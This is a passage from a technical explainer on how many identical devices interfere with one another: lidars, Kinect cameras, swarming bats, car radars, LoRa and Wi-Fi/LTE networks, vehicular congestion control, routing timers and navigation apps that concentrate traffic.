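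Another way is to replace each pulse with a coded series of pulses and accept only light that carries the right code. The design in *Alien Pulse Rejection* combines a random code, a random label for the beam's direction and a checksum, and discards any signal in which one of the three is wrong. In simulations of two cars driving near a concrete barrier, single-pulse lidars suffered interference and coded ones rejected it. *Mid-infrared laser chaos lidar* (2025) describes a laser that produces irregular pulse trains by itself, so it doesn't need the fast, costly electronics that impose a random code. The receiver compares the returning light with a stored copy of the outgoing signal, which another unit's pulses do not match.

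Remedies that work for two units can fail for five. In *D2SR* (Rathnayake, Sabbella and colleagues, 2024), each lidar shifted its active period when it detected interference, without communicating with the others. On a moving robot, this cut the share of frames with interference by 75.1%. But *Dynamic, Decentralized Spatial Code Reuse for OCDMA LiDAR in Robot Swarms* (Alomari, 2026) reports that the method's reduction in interference fell from 70.3% with two lidars to 3.5% with five. A lidar that shifts its timing without knowing which slots are taken can land on one already in use, and this becomes more likely as the slots fill up.

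Codes can also run out, because N robots need N codes if each keeps its own permanently. Alomari's alternative lets distant robots share a code, as long as any two within interference range have different ones. This is a graph-colouring problem in which each robot is a point, each colour is a code, and a line joins any two robots that can interfere, so joined points need different colours. The number of codes needed is at most one more than the largest number of neighbours any robot has. If density stays constant as N grows, that largest number grows only as ln N / ln ln N.

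The simulated robots broadcast their positions and codes by radio, and when two neighbours hold the same code, the one that adopted it more recently switches. In a warehouse, 15 robots needed about half as many codes as under permanent assignment, and 120 robots needed about a twelfth, or roughly ten codes. With the same small number of codes, coordination cut the risk of clashes by 30–40% compared with switching blindly. But these savings depend on constant density, because each robot has more neighbours if more robots crowd into the same warehouse. Alomari leaves that case to future work, and no hardware test has yet confirmed the simulation.

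### Depth cameras with overlapping dots

Microsoft's first Kinect, a games accessory released in 2010, projects a fixed pattern of infrared dots. A camera a few centimetres from the projector records where the dots land. Each dot shifts sideways in the image by an amount that depends on the distance to the surface, so software can match a small patch of dots to a stored pattern, measure the shift and calculate the depth.

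If a second Kinect points at the same surface, its dots fall among those of the first. A patch of dots may then match nothing in the stored pattern, which leaves a hole in the depth map. The Kinect's projector covers the whole scene continuously, so it lacks the protection that narrow beams and short pulses would give.

Butler, Izadi and colleagues (2012), in *Shake’n’sense*, solved much of this problem without changing the electronics or software. They made a Kinect vibrate slightly by attaching a small motor with an off-centre weight. Its projector and camera moved together, so the camera still saw its own dots almost sharply. Another Kinect's dots moved relative to the vibrating camera and blurred, so the vibrating Kinect could easily reject them and recover most of the missing depth. The vibration also blurred the camera's own image a little, according to a passage from the paper quoted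 in Image Sensors World's *Crosstalk Reduction Between Multiple Structured Light Cameras* (2013).

The method works because each camera moves differently from the others. It would fail if all the cameras were mounted on one rigid, vibrating frame, because the cameras and their patterns would all move together.

### Bats that hunt and fly in groups

Some bats fly in enormous groups while relying on echoes of their own calls. *How swarming bats can use the collective soundscape for obstacle avoidance* mentions colonies of up to a million bats and distinguishes two ways in which other bats' calls can interfere. They can drown out an echo, similar to the raised noise floor of a car radar, or they can make it hard for a bat to pick out its own echo among many, similar to a ghost target.

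Many researchers have suggested that bats solve the problem by shifting the frequency of their calls away from their neighbours'. Mazar and Yovel (2020), in *A sensorimotor model shows why a spectral jamming avoidance response does not help bats*, tested this idea in a simulation of bats hunting moths. Whenever a neighbour's call blocked the echo from the nearest moth, the bat shifted its own call 2 kilohertz away from the neighbour's frequency, and it kept shifting the call while the blocking continued.

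The shift made no significant difference to the number of moths caught. It reduced blocked echoes by at most 4.5% while bats were searching and had no significant effect once they were chasing a moth, when the echoes were louder. Bats change their calls during a hunt anyway, so two bats at different stages already sound different. Even when Mazar and Yovel gave all the bats the same repertoire of calls, they did not hunt significantly worse.

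The simulation could also run without masking, which separates the effects of crowding from those of the bats' own noise. Without masking, raising the density from 1 to 20 bats per 100 square metres still cut each bat's captures by 36% to 67%, depending on the number of moths, because bats competed for prey and had to avoid one another. Masking added a smaller loss. With 20 bats and 10 moths in that area, it lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 34% to 26%.

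Evidence from live bats is mixed. In *No evidence for spectral jamming avoidance in echolocation behavior of foraging pipistrelle bats*, Götze, Koblitz and colleagues (2016) recorded wild pipistrelles that raised their call frequency near another bat, but the whole change fitted the way bats normally respond to any object that interests them. *Self-organized spectral adjustment in echolocation sounds within group-flying bats* describes another species, *Miniopterus fuliginosus*, that shifts its frequency in the laboratory when loudspeakers play certain artificial calls. Species may therefore differ, and a shift in frequency does not prove that the bat hears better afterwards.

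### Two thousand bats leaving a cave

In *Onboard recordings reveal how bats maneuver under severe acoustic interference*, Goldshtein, Mazar and colleagues (2025) studied greater mouse-tailed bats in northern Israel. About 2,000 of them leave one cave within a minute through an opening of roughly 3 square metres. The team tracked 96 bats over two summers and analysed sound from microphones that four bats carried within the main group.

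At 25 m from the cave, the microphones picked up other bats' calls in the same frequency band 45% of the time. At 200 m, which the bats reached about 25 seconds later, this had fallen to 36%. The share of time in which those calls were louder than the expected echo from the nearest neighbour fell less, from 42% to 39%. These percentages are rough because they come from only four bats, which varied widely.

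When masking was heavier, the bats made shorter, quieter and more frequent calls at a higher pitch, as bats do near any obstacle. Since they all changed in the same direction, their calls became no easier to tell apart, and calling more often made clashes more likely. Spreading out as they flew helped more, because it left each bat with fewer close neighbours. The group was 130 m wide at 300 m from the cave and up to a kilometre wide at 2.5 km.

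The microphones could not record most of the faint echoes, so the researchers used a model to estimate how many the bats missed. Near the cave mouth, other calls blocked 94% of the echoes from bats within about 3 m, but only 63% of those from bats within 1 m. The fourth-power rule for radar echoes applies here too, so an echo from 1 m is 81 times as strong as one from 3 m. Each new call gives the bat another chance to detect its neighbour. If each echo from a close neighbour had an independent 63% chance of being blocked, ten in a row would be blocked only 1% of the time. Interference that persisted from call to call would make such runs more common, as it does for radars that keep interfering with each other on a fixed frequency.

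The model predicted an average of 1.2 collisions per bat over the first 1.3 km, mostly at the cave entrance, but videos showed hardly any. The model probably overestimates the danger, because the simulated bats flew in two dimensions and used only echolocation. It also suggests that a bat has usually begun to turn away before a collision, which softens the impact. When the team raised the simulated flow from 25 to 115 bats per second, the maximum collision rate rose from 0.8 to 3.6 per minute, roughly in proportion to the number of bats, with no sudden breakdown.

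Other simulations showed a larger effect inside the cave. In *Agent-based modeling reveals how bats navigate dense group emergences*, a bat flying alone always got out within 15 seconds. At a density of 100 bats per 3 square metres, acoustic interference reduced the share that got out in that time from 86% to 63% for Kuhl's pipistrelles and from 91% to 67% for mouse-tailed bats.

### Why some crowds cope

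Much of the difference between these cases comes from beam width, duty cycle (the share of time a unit spends transmitting) and the similarity of the signals. A lidar that fires a 20-nanosecond pulse every 10 microseconds transmits 0.2% of the time and lights a tiny patch. The first Kinect lights its whole view all the time with a fixed pattern, so even two units can spoil each other's images.

Bats fall in between. In the model by Goldshtein and colleagues, a bat calls for roughly a tenth of the time, with a 12-millisecond call about every 100 milliseconds while searching and a 2-millisecond call about every 20 milliseconds while closing in on an object. That is enough to cause heavy masking in a dense group of bats with very similar calls, yet the bats rarely collide. Large numbers of near-identical emitters therefore do not always cause serious failure.

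The number of units within range matters more than the total number. A bat leaving the cave has 2,000 companions, but only the few nearest can hit it, and their echoes are the loudest. Bats can also spread out, which cars in dense traffic cannot do. And a bat can recover from a light collision in mid-air, so it can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable for a car.

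## Radio devices that share a band

Before a regulator opens a radio band to a new kind of device, it has to estimate how large numbers of these devices will affect the services already using the band. Radio engineers use two kinds of calculation for this. A single-entry study calculates the interference from one transmitter at a victim receiver. An aggregate study adds up the interference from all the transmitters the receiver picks up at once.

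In decibels, the single-entry calculation is a simple sum:

Interference = transmitted power + antenna gains − losses along the path

To find the total interference, the engineer converts each result to watts and adds them. N signals that arrive with equal power raise the interference by 10 log₁₀ N decibels compared with one, so ten signals add 10 dB and a thousand add 30 dB. Real transmitters are at different distances and point in different directions, so the study also needs assumptions about how many there are, how often they transmit and what lies between them and the receiver.

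### Car radars and radio telescopes

Radio telescopes observe molecules in space at some of the frequencies that car radars use. When the industry asked for more powerful radars, the Electronic Communications Committee (ECC), a body of European regulators, studied both kinds of interference. The ECC's *Radiodetermination equipment for ground based vehicular applications in 77-81 GHz* (2023) used a limit of about 10⁻¹⁹ watts of received power, averaged over 2,000 seconds.

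The single-entry study assumed one car with one long-range radar pointing straight at the telescope, with no buildings or trees in the way. It also assumed that the radar transmits 30% of the time, which makes its average power in that direction equivalent to 3 watts. To meet the limit, the signal has to weaken by about 194 dB before it reaches the telescope. For NOEMA in the French Alps and the Sardinia Radio Telescope, this meant keeping the car up to about 50 km away, depending on the direction.

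For the aggregate study, ECC placed cars at random on road maps of a 200 km by 200 km area around each telescope, with 3.6 cars per kilometre on main roads and 0.1 on residential streets. This put at least tens of thousands of cars around NOEMA. Each car's radars faced along its road or out from its corners, and the model included hills, buildings and vegetation. ECC ran 100 simulations per site, each with 200 successive sets of car positions.

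The total almost always exceeded the limit, so ECC calculated how large a zone without active radars each telescope would need.

| Telescope | Setting | Zone radius, one long-range radar per car | Zone radius, four corner radars added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pico Veleta, Spain | Mountain | 60.2 km | 69.2 km |
| Medicina, Italy | Flat plain | 50.2 km | 65.2 km |
| NOEMA, France | Mountain top | 48.2 km | 52.8 km |
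| Sardinia, Italy | Partly shielded by mountains | 24.2 km | 39.8 km |
| Metsähovi, Finland | Flat countryside | 5.8 km | 15.2 km |
| Effelsberg, Germany | Valley | 1.8 km | 2.2 km |

The two studies roughly agree for NOEMA. In Sardinia, the whole fleet with one radar per car needs a zone of 24 km, half the distance that the single-entry study gave for one car. That study aimed its car at the telescope over open ground, whereas most cars in the simulation faced elsewhere or had something in front of them. A worst-case assumption about direction can make up for leaving out the other cars, but it may not. Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the number of cars, because they also differ in realism.

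ECC calculated the combined interference from many cars only for radio telescopes. For amateur radio stations, it found that a single car could interfere from as far as 35.7 km away. The only remedy it studied was switching radars off near telescopes, which it warned would make driver-assistance functions less reliable.

### Car radars and fixed links

Mobile networks often connect their base stations by narrow radio beams between dishes. Some of these fixed links use frequencies just below and just above the car radar band, and radars leak a little power into those frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union's *Compatibility between point-to-point applications in the fixed service* (2017) calculated the effect on a dish 3 to 20 m high that looks along a road. The limit required the interference to stay 20 dB below the receiver's own noise, and the study also tried a looser limit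 of 10 dB below.

The single-entry study moved one car along the nearest lane. The aggregate study filled up to three lanes with cars, mostly 100 per lane, and accounted for cars blocking one another's signals by up to 22 dB. With long-range radars, one car exceeded the stricter limit by up to 30 dB, and many cars together exceeded it by up to 40 dB. The greatest distance at which interference could occur rose only from 13.1 to 15 km. If the signals from 300 cars had all reached the dish with equal power, they would have added 25 dB instead of 10, but distance and shielding weakened most of them.

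The two studies gave different results for short-range radars at the corners of the car. In the single-entry study, interference from one car stayed at least 3 dB below the stricter limit, and ITU saw no potential for harmful interference as long as the radars pointed 45° away from the direction of travel. Many cars together exceeded the same limit by up to 2 dB, which an engineer who had done only the single-entry study would have missed. ITU considered this marginal because it happened only close to the dish and for short periods, and the cars never exceeded the looser limit.

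More traffic also had opposite effects on the two types of radar. The table shows the highest interference relative to the stricter limit. The two columns assume different dishes, so the trend within each column matters more than the difference between them.

| Distance between cars | Long-range radars | Short-range corner radars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +32 dB | 0 dB |
| 20 m | +33 dB | −2 dB |
| 50 m | +40 dB | −5 dB |

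Long-range radars interfere from far away at a low angle, so in dense traffic other cars block their signals. Corner radars interfere when they are near the dish, where their signals probably pass over neighbouring roofs. ITU did not estimate how often these situations would arise or how they would affect the data on the link.

### How throughput falls on a shared channel

In both regulatory studies, the interference affected a different service. Identical devices that send messages on one channel interfere with one another. The simplest rule for sharing a channel is ALOHA, named after a radio network that the University of Hawaii built around 1970. Each device sends a packet as soon as it has one, without checking whether another device is transmitting.

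Suppose every packet lasts a time T, and all the devices together start an average of G packets in each period of length T, at random moments. A packet that starts at time t collides with any other that starts between t − T and t + T. This window is 2T long, so on average it contains 2G other packets. For random (Poisson) arrivals, the chance that it contains none is e^(−2G). The throughput S, the share of time in which the channel carries packets that arrive intact, is therefore

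S = G e^(−2G)

The derivative, (1 − 2G) e^(−2G), is zero at G = 1/2. The maximum throughput is 1/(2e), or 18.4%.

In slotted ALOHA, the devices share a clock and start packets only at the beginning of a time slot of length T. A packet then collides only with others in its own slot, so the window shrinks to T and the throughput becomes S = G e^(−G). The throughput peaks at G = 1, where it equals 1/e, or 36.8%.

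| Load G | Packets that get through, pure ALOHA | Throughput, pure ALOHA | Throughput, slotted ALOHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| 1 | 14% | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.7% | 27.1% |

If N devices each transmit for a small fraction p of the time, a packet gets through with a probability of about e^(−2(N−1)p). For a single device, this probability is exactly 1 whatever p is, because a device can't collide with itself. A test with one device on a quiet channel would show perfect delivery.

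Once throughput has peaked, extra traffic lowers it. Devices that resend lost packets can make this worse, since each resend adds traffic and more traffic causes more losses. This failure combines crowding with self-generated noise, because the devices compete for airtime and their packets destroy one another through interference.

### LoRa networks with many devices

LoRa is a low-power, long-range radio technology for devices such as gas meters and smoke alarms. In LoRaWAN, its common form, devices send to a gateway under ALOHA rules. Raising a setting called the spreading factor increases range but lowers speed, and each step up roughly doubles a packet's time on air. Signals with different spreading factors interfere little with one another, so they act almost like separate channels.

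In *Do LoRa Low-Power Wide-Area Networks Scale?*, Bor, Roedig and colleagues (2016) measured what happens when two packets collide. The stronger packet could survive if it started no more than three symbols (the short units of a LoRa signal) after the weaker one. If it started later, both were lost. The researchers then built this "capture effect" into a simulation in which each device sent 20 bytes every 16.7 minutes.

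In one paper's simulations, a gateway with typical LoRaWAN settings could serve 64 devices before delivery fell below 90%. The original version of the paper gave a higher number because a bug in the simulator counted some collided packets as received. Each device transmits for about 0.13% of the time, so the ALOHA formula predicts a limit of about 40 devices. The capture effect, in which the gateway can still receive the stronger of two colliding packets, explains the difference. With slower settings and 200 devices, the simulated delivery rate was 51% without capture and 64% with it.

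In *Low Power Wide Area Network Analysis* (2016), Georgiou and Raza reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of one gateway and up to 2,000 devices. In their model, the probability that a device gets its packet through falls exponentially as devices are added. The model assumes that transmissions with different spreading factors do not interfere with each other. *Scalability Analysis of a LoRa Network under Imperfect Orthogonality* (2018) drops this assumption, which can only lower the estimated probability of success.

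Bor and colleagues also found two ways to deliver over 90% of packets from more than 1,000 devices. One was to give every device the fastest settings that still reached the gateway, though they considered this impractical because it leaves little protection against other interference and needs regular adjustment. The other was to keep the slow settings and install 24 gateways, since only one of them has to receive each packet. With those settings and a single gateway, 1,000 devices would get only 19% of their packets through.

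European rules limit how much each device may transmit, often to 0.1% of the time, but this limits the total load only if the number of devices is also limited. 1,000 devices that all obey the rule can together produce a load of G = 1, at which pure ALOHA delivers 14% of packets.

Two later studies measured working city networks. In *Characterizing Packet Loss in City-Scale LoRaWAN Deployment*, Liu, Mu and colleagues analysed eight months of data from 66,556 devices and 544 gateways in Shanghai. Devices in Putuo district lost an average of 42.9% of their packets, compared with 24.35% in Yangpu district. Putuo had about three times as many devices in a slightly smaller area, which suggests that collisions caused some of the extra loss. But Putuo also had weaker signals and more devices outside the effective range of a gateway, so the comparison cannot show how much each cause contributed.

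Changes over time give better evidence of collisions. At one typical gateway, losses rose on days with more packets, and one door sensor lost more during the day, when people opened doors more often, than at night. Liu and colleagues also found that door sensors, which report every five minutes, lost a much larger share of their packets than smoke alarms, which report once a day. They attribute the gap to collisions and drained batteries. Collisions alone should not produce such a gap, because under ALOHA a packet's chance of getting through depends on the traffic from other devices, so a busy and a quiet sensor on the same channel would lose about the same share. Differences in the sensors' locations may contribute to the gap. Two door sensors with the same five-minute timer may also keep colliding, once they collide, until their clocks drift apart.

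The second network did far better. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Citywide LoRa Network Deployment and Operation*, studied 19,821 devices, nearly all gas meters, and 100 gateways across 130 km². There, 94.4% of the gas meters lost less than 5% of their packets. They traced the remaining losses mainly to blind spots, some even close to gateways, where buildings or metal cabinets blocked the signal.

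These results are consistent with the simulations. By default each device sent four packets a day, whereas a simulated device sent 86, so the whole network produced only as much traffic as about 920 simulated devices. It also spread this traffic over eight channels, and 16 to 24 gateways received each packet on average. The load matters more than the number of devices. Tong and colleagues note that earlier testbeds imitated large networks by making a few dozen devices transmit very often. This can reproduce the load but misses the blind spots that thousands of devices encounter in basements and cupboards.

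### LTE beside Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi devices avoid many collisions by listening before they transmit. A device waits until the channel is quiet, then waits a random extra time. After each failed transmission, it picks that extra time from a wider range. Neighbouring Wi-Fi networks can share a channel reasonably well because they all follow these rules.

In the mid-2010s, mobile companies proposed using the 5 GHz Wi-Fi band for LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard. LTE was built for bands used by a single operator, so its base stations schedule their transmissions without checking for other transmissions. The companies developed two ways to share the band. LTE-U, which Qualcomm and Verizon promoted for countries such as the United States, used duty cycling, in which the base station measured how busy the channel was and then alternated between transmitting and staying silent. Licensed Assisted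 Access (LAA), which the standards body 3GPP completed in 2016, used listen-before-talk, as European and Japanese rules required.

If LTE-U shares a channel with Wi-Fi by duty cycling and transmits half the time, Wi-Fi gets less than half its former throughput, because each LTE burst can destroy a Wi-Fi packet already on its way. Wi-Fi equipment may also respond to these losses as it would to a weak signal and switch to a slower speed. Its packets then take longer to send, so they are more likely to overlap with the next burst.

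Another dispute was over how strong a signal must be before a device waits for it to end. A Wi-Fi device waits for other Wi-Fi signals at −82 dBm or above, a very faint level, because it can recognise their format. It waits for unfamiliar signals, such as LTE, only at −62 dBm or above, which is a hundred times stronger. When an LTE signal falls between these levels, the Wi-Fi device transmits over it, and the two can corrupt each other's packets.

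In 2015, Google told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that LTE-U had coexisted poorly with Wi-Fi in many situations in its tests, particularly at intermediate signal levels. Qualcomm reported that in its own tests LTE-U harmed Wi-Fi less than a second Wi-Fi network did. Both sides broadly accepted that an LTE cell should do no more harm than another Wi-Fi network in its place, but they disagreed about which signal levels and layouts a fair test should include. In September 2016, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, published a test plan that Qualcomm had criticised as biased. The FCC approved the first LTE-U equipment in February 2017, but US operators later deployed mostly LAA.

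Listening before transmitting did not prevent all interference. Researchers at the University of Chicago placed Wi-Fi access points near a working LAA base station and found that Wi-Fi lost throughput when the two transmitters could not detect each other but a user's device could detect both. This happens because a transmitter checks the channel at its own location, but collisions occur at the receiver. Testing a single pair of units close enough to detect each other would not reveal this problem.

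### When identical controllers act together

Devices can also measure how busy a channel is and adjust how much they send. Some cars broadcast their position and speed to nearby vehicles several times a second, and a European standard makes them send less often when the channel is busy. In the standard's reactive form, each car uses a table to set its message rate from the load it measures. If all the cars measure the same load and change their rates together, the load swings up and down.

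Suppose 100 cars share a channel and each message occupies it for 0.5 milliseconds. Once a second, all the cars check the channel at the same time. Each then sends ten messages a second if the channel is less than 40% busy, or two if it is busier. When all the cars send ten, the channel is 50% busy, so they all drop to two. The channel is then 10% busy, so they all return to ten, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A single car would keep the channel only 0.5% busy, so it would never change its rate. If the 100 cars checked one after another, each with an up-to-date measurement, the load would stay near 40%, but identical cars would get unequal shares, with about 75 sending ten messages a second and 25 sending two.

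Gradual adjustment can fail in the same way when there are enough cars. Suppose each car changes its rate every second by k times the gap between a target load and the measured load. If one extra message per second adds m to the load, N cars together multiply the gap by

1 − N m k

at every step. Let m = 0.0005, as above, and k = 20, so the factor is 1 − 0.01N. One car reduces the gap smoothly by 1% a second, and 100 cars close it in one step. With 200 cars the factor is −1, so the load overshoots by as much as it was off before and never settles. With more than 200, the swings grow until the cars reach their highest or lowest permitted rate. The controller in each car is the same throughout, and a test with one car, or even 100, would show it working properly. If a random quarter of the cars adjusted in any given second, the average correction would be a quarter as large, and the limit would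 rise to 800 cars.

Standards engineers found the problem in simulations of the real rules, and a 2015 technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) includes a simulation study of synchronisation. In *Stability Challenges and Enhancements for Vehicular Channel Congestion Control Approaches*, Rostami, Cheng and colleagues showed that the reactive method can oscillate strongly, and compared it with a method that moves gradually towards a target load. *An empirical study of Unfairness and Oscillation in ETSI DCC* simulated a later version of the standard and found that it shared the channel more fairly, but the load still fluctuated considerably. Combining several control methods made the cars' settings oscillate severely.

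### Routing timers and random delay

Cars that respond to the same channel load share a signal. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) showed that machines can synchronize even when they start at different times and have no common clock. They studied routers, the computers that direct internet traffic, which regularly send one another updates about available routes. The problem had shown up as lost data. Slides from the University of Michigan's *Advanced Computer Networks* course describe an experiment in which 1,000 test messages were sent one second apart between Berkeley and MIT, and losses occurred at regular intervals.

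In the model, when a router's timer runs out, the router prepares and sends its update before restarting the timer. If another router's update arrives in the meantime, the first router processes that too before restarting. Both routers then finish and restart their timers at about the same time, so their next updates also coincide.

If the timer runs for 120 seconds and each update takes 0.1 seconds to handle, a router on its own has a cycle of 120.1 seconds. A group of five has a cycle of 120.5 seconds because each member handles five updates before it restarts its timer. The group therefore falls 0.4 seconds further behind the lone routers in every round, until it coincides with one of them and absorbs it. A larger group falls behind faster and meets the next router sooner.

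This feedback makes the change abrupt. Small random variations in timing let routers break away from a group. As long as they break away faster than they join, the updates stay spread out, but past a certain point nearly all the routers end up in one group. Floyd and Jacobson describe this as a phase transition. They found that adding a single router could tip a network from one state to the other, so measurements on a slightly smaller network would have given little warning.

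Their remedy was to add to each timer a random amount that is large compared with the time it takes to handle an update. Similarly, the 1995 standard for BGP, the protocol that connects the internet's separate networks, has routers multiply certain timers by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, according to the text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Jitter*. Britain's rule that car chargers wait for a random time applies the same idea to the power grid. The copies must draw their random numbers independently, since identical devices that start from the same seed will all choose the same delay.

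Random delay spreads demand out but adds no capacity. Suppose 1,000 LoRa devices restart together after a power cut and each has to send one packet lasting 1.3 seconds on the same channel. If they all send at once, all the packets collide. If each waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, the load is still 2.2 packets per packet duration (G = 2.2), and pure ALOHA delivers only about 1% of them. To deliver 90%, the devices would have to spread their packets over almost seven hours.

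## Route guidance that sends many vehicles the same way

A navigation service such as Google Maps or TomTom estimates the travel time on each road and recommends the fastest route. Its users all respond to the same information, and their combined response changes the travel times. If every driver takes the recommended route, it can become the slowest.

### Two roads and 2,000 cars

Suppose 2,000 cars an hour drive from a suburb to a city centre, and two identical roads, A and B, lead there. If n cars take a road in a given hour, each of them needs

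t = 10 + n/100 minutes

Out of habit, 70% of drivers take road A, so it carries 1,400 cars and takes 24 minutes, while road B carries 600 and takes 16. The average trip lasts 21.6 minutes.

One driver now installs an app that recommends whichever road was faster in the previous hour. The app recommends B, and the driver arrives in 16 minutes. The extra car makes no noticeable difference to anyone else.

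If half the drivers use the app, it sends all 1,000 to B, which 300 other drivers take by habit. B now takes 23 minutes and A only 17, so in the next hour the app recommends A. A fills with 1,700 cars and takes 27 minutes, while B takes 13. An hour later the app sends its users back to B. They are on the slower road every time. If all 2,000 drivers use the app, it sends them all down one road, which takes 30 minutes, and leaves the other empty.

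The service could instead split its recommendations. If it guided half the drivers, it would send 300 of them to A and 700 to B, so that each road carried 1,000 cars and took 20 minutes.

| Drivers guided | Same advice: guided drivers | Same advice: other drivers | Same advice: everyone | Split advice: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 min | 21.6 min | 21.6 min | 21.6 min |
| 10% | 17.4 min | 21.0 min | 20.7 min | 20.7 min |
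| Half | 25 min | 20.8 min | 22.9 min | 20 min |
| All | 30 min | – | 30 min | 20 min |

Identical advice helps until about 29% of drivers follow it, because up to that share road B stays faster even when every guided car takes it. Just past that point, traffic begins to swing between the roads and the whole gain disappears. Choosing between the roads is a version of the El Farol game.

*Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) reports a similar reversal, in which app users either save time at the expense of other drivers or get locked into slower trips themselves, depending on how many people use the app.

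### How old information causes jams

The app in the example reacts to data that are an hour old. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of such delays in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*. In their model, cars enter two equal roads at a constant rate, and drivers tend to choose the road with the shorter reported time. With a short delay, any imbalance between the roads dies out. Beyond a critical delay, traffic swings between the roads by growing amounts until one is so crowded that cars leave it more slowly than they enter. That road jams, nearly all new drivers choose the other, and it jams too. Both roads could have carried the traffic if drivers had known the current travel times.

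The researchers then simulated individual cars on a grid of streets and gave travel times to only some drivers, while the rest picked at random among the shortest routes. When the data were nearly current, the network could carry the most traffic with every driver informed. When the data were older, it could carry more if some drivers had no travel times, because their random choices dampened the swings. With very old data, the network could do better with every driver choosing at random than with every driver following the travel times. Averaging the reported times over a long period also helped when the data were old, but it made matters worse when they were fresh, because averaging adds a delay to the data.

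Swings can also arise when only one road is congested. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated a freeway partly blocked by a stalled vehicle and a bypass that never became congested. Drivers who followed reported travel times produced oscillations lasting about 1,000 seconds, roughly the time the freeway queue took to clear.

### Fastest for each driver, slower for all

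Perfectly current information would end the swings but would not always minimise travel time. Suppose road B is now a wide ring road that takes 20 minutes no matter how many cars use it. Well-informed drivers will use A until it also takes 20 minutes, which happens at 1,000 cars. The average trip then lasts 20 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching. Traffic engineers call this state a Wardrop equilibrium.

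If only 500 drivers took A, the trip would take them 15 minutes, and the average for all 2,000 drivers would fall to 18.75 minutes. Drivers don't reach this result on their own because they don't take into account the delay they cause others. Each car on A adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of every other car there, so with 1,000 cars on A, one more driver would add about 10 minutes in total to other people's trips. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes this as an externality, like pollution from a factory.

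*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) applied this kind of analysis to navigation apps. It modelled Los Angeles with app users, who knew every road, and other drivers, who had limited knowledge of small ones. As app use rose, average travel times and total miles driven fell, but more drivers spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on small roads, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). These roads had carried little traffic before, so each additional 10% of guided drivers increased their traffic by a large proportion.

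In another of the group's examples, from *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), the app moved traffic onto main city streets until travel times on the alternative routes became equal, at about 17% app use. Once travel times are equal, a shortcut no longer saves its users time, but the people who live along it still have the extra traffic.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) reviews theoretical work on the "informational Braess' paradox", in which telling drivers about more routes can increase total travel time. In this work, inefficiency is greatest when every driver knows every route.

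### Florence, Milan and Rome

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated a morning peak hour in three Italian cities. They estimated trips from GPS records of private cars and requested routes from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom options (fastest, shortest and eco-routing). For each service, they raised the share of guided cars from 0 to 100% in steps of 10% and repeated every simulation ten times, choosing the guided cars at random each time.

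The table gives the change in CO₂ emissions in heavy traffic, compared with no guidance. The numbers of cars come from an earlier version, *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024).

| City and services | Cars | Share guided at lowest emissions | Change at that share | Change with all guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
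| Florence, all six | 30,000 | 70–80% | −26 to −28% | −24 to −27% |
| Milan, Google and TomTom | 65,000 | 100% | −20 to −22% | −20 to −22% |
| Milan, Mapbox and Bing | 65,000 | 60–70% | −12 to −13% | −9 to −11% |
| Rome, TomTom shortest and eco | 75,000 | 60–70% | −5% | −3 to −4% |
| Rome, other four | 75,000 | 20–40% | −2 to −4% | +0.5 to +9% |

Rome was the only city where full adoption of some services left emissions higher than no guidance. In Florence the benefit levelled off and shrank slightly, while in Milan four of the six services kept reducing emissions up to full adoption. Even eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, worked best below full adoption in Florence and Rome, because a route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when thousands take it.

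When every car was guided, the number of road segments that at least one car used also fell, by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Traffic moved towards highways and other major roads. These make up only about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence.

Cornacchia and colleagues first sent all cars from one origin to one destination on an artificial grid of streets. As more cars followed the fastest route, traffic concentrated on fewer streets, but emissions kept falling. When the researchers added a second stream of cars that crossed the first, the emissions savings levelled off because the two streams had to share junctions.

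Using several services did not help much either. Routes from different services overlapped by 76% on average, and a simulated market with four equal competitors produced emissions close to the average of what each service produced alone. The mixed market did spread cars over somewhat more roads at full adoption.

### What the studies assume about other drivers

The apps sent drivers onto small roads in the Los Angeles study but onto big roads in the Italian one. Much of the difference may come from how the researchers modelled drivers without guidance.

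The drivers without apps in Los Angeles know little about small roads and mostly stay on large ones, so an app can only show them more options. For each unguided car in the Italian study, the software multiplies the expected time on each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, then picks the fastest route. Two such cars making the same trip may take quite different routes, including slow ones through side streets. The study therefore starts with a city where drivers are already spread out, often inefficiently, which could inflate both the early savings and the later concentration. The results were similar when the upper limit was 3 or 7, but real drivers may follow habits and road signs in ways that no random multiplier captures.

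The Italian simulations also used typical traffic data instead of live conditions, so a service could not steer cars away from a jam it had just caused. Cornacchia and colleagues think continuous feedback between drivers and services would make concentration worse. The two-road example shows how this could happen with old data, but fresh data could reduce concentration.

### Residential streets full of app traffic

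In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, until some residents could not get out of their driveways. The town closed many streets to through traffic during commuting hours and set heavy fines for drivers from elsewhere. According to Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*, neighbouring towns did the same, and local businesses suffered. Residents in other places had tried to divert similar traffic by reporting fake accidents to the apps.

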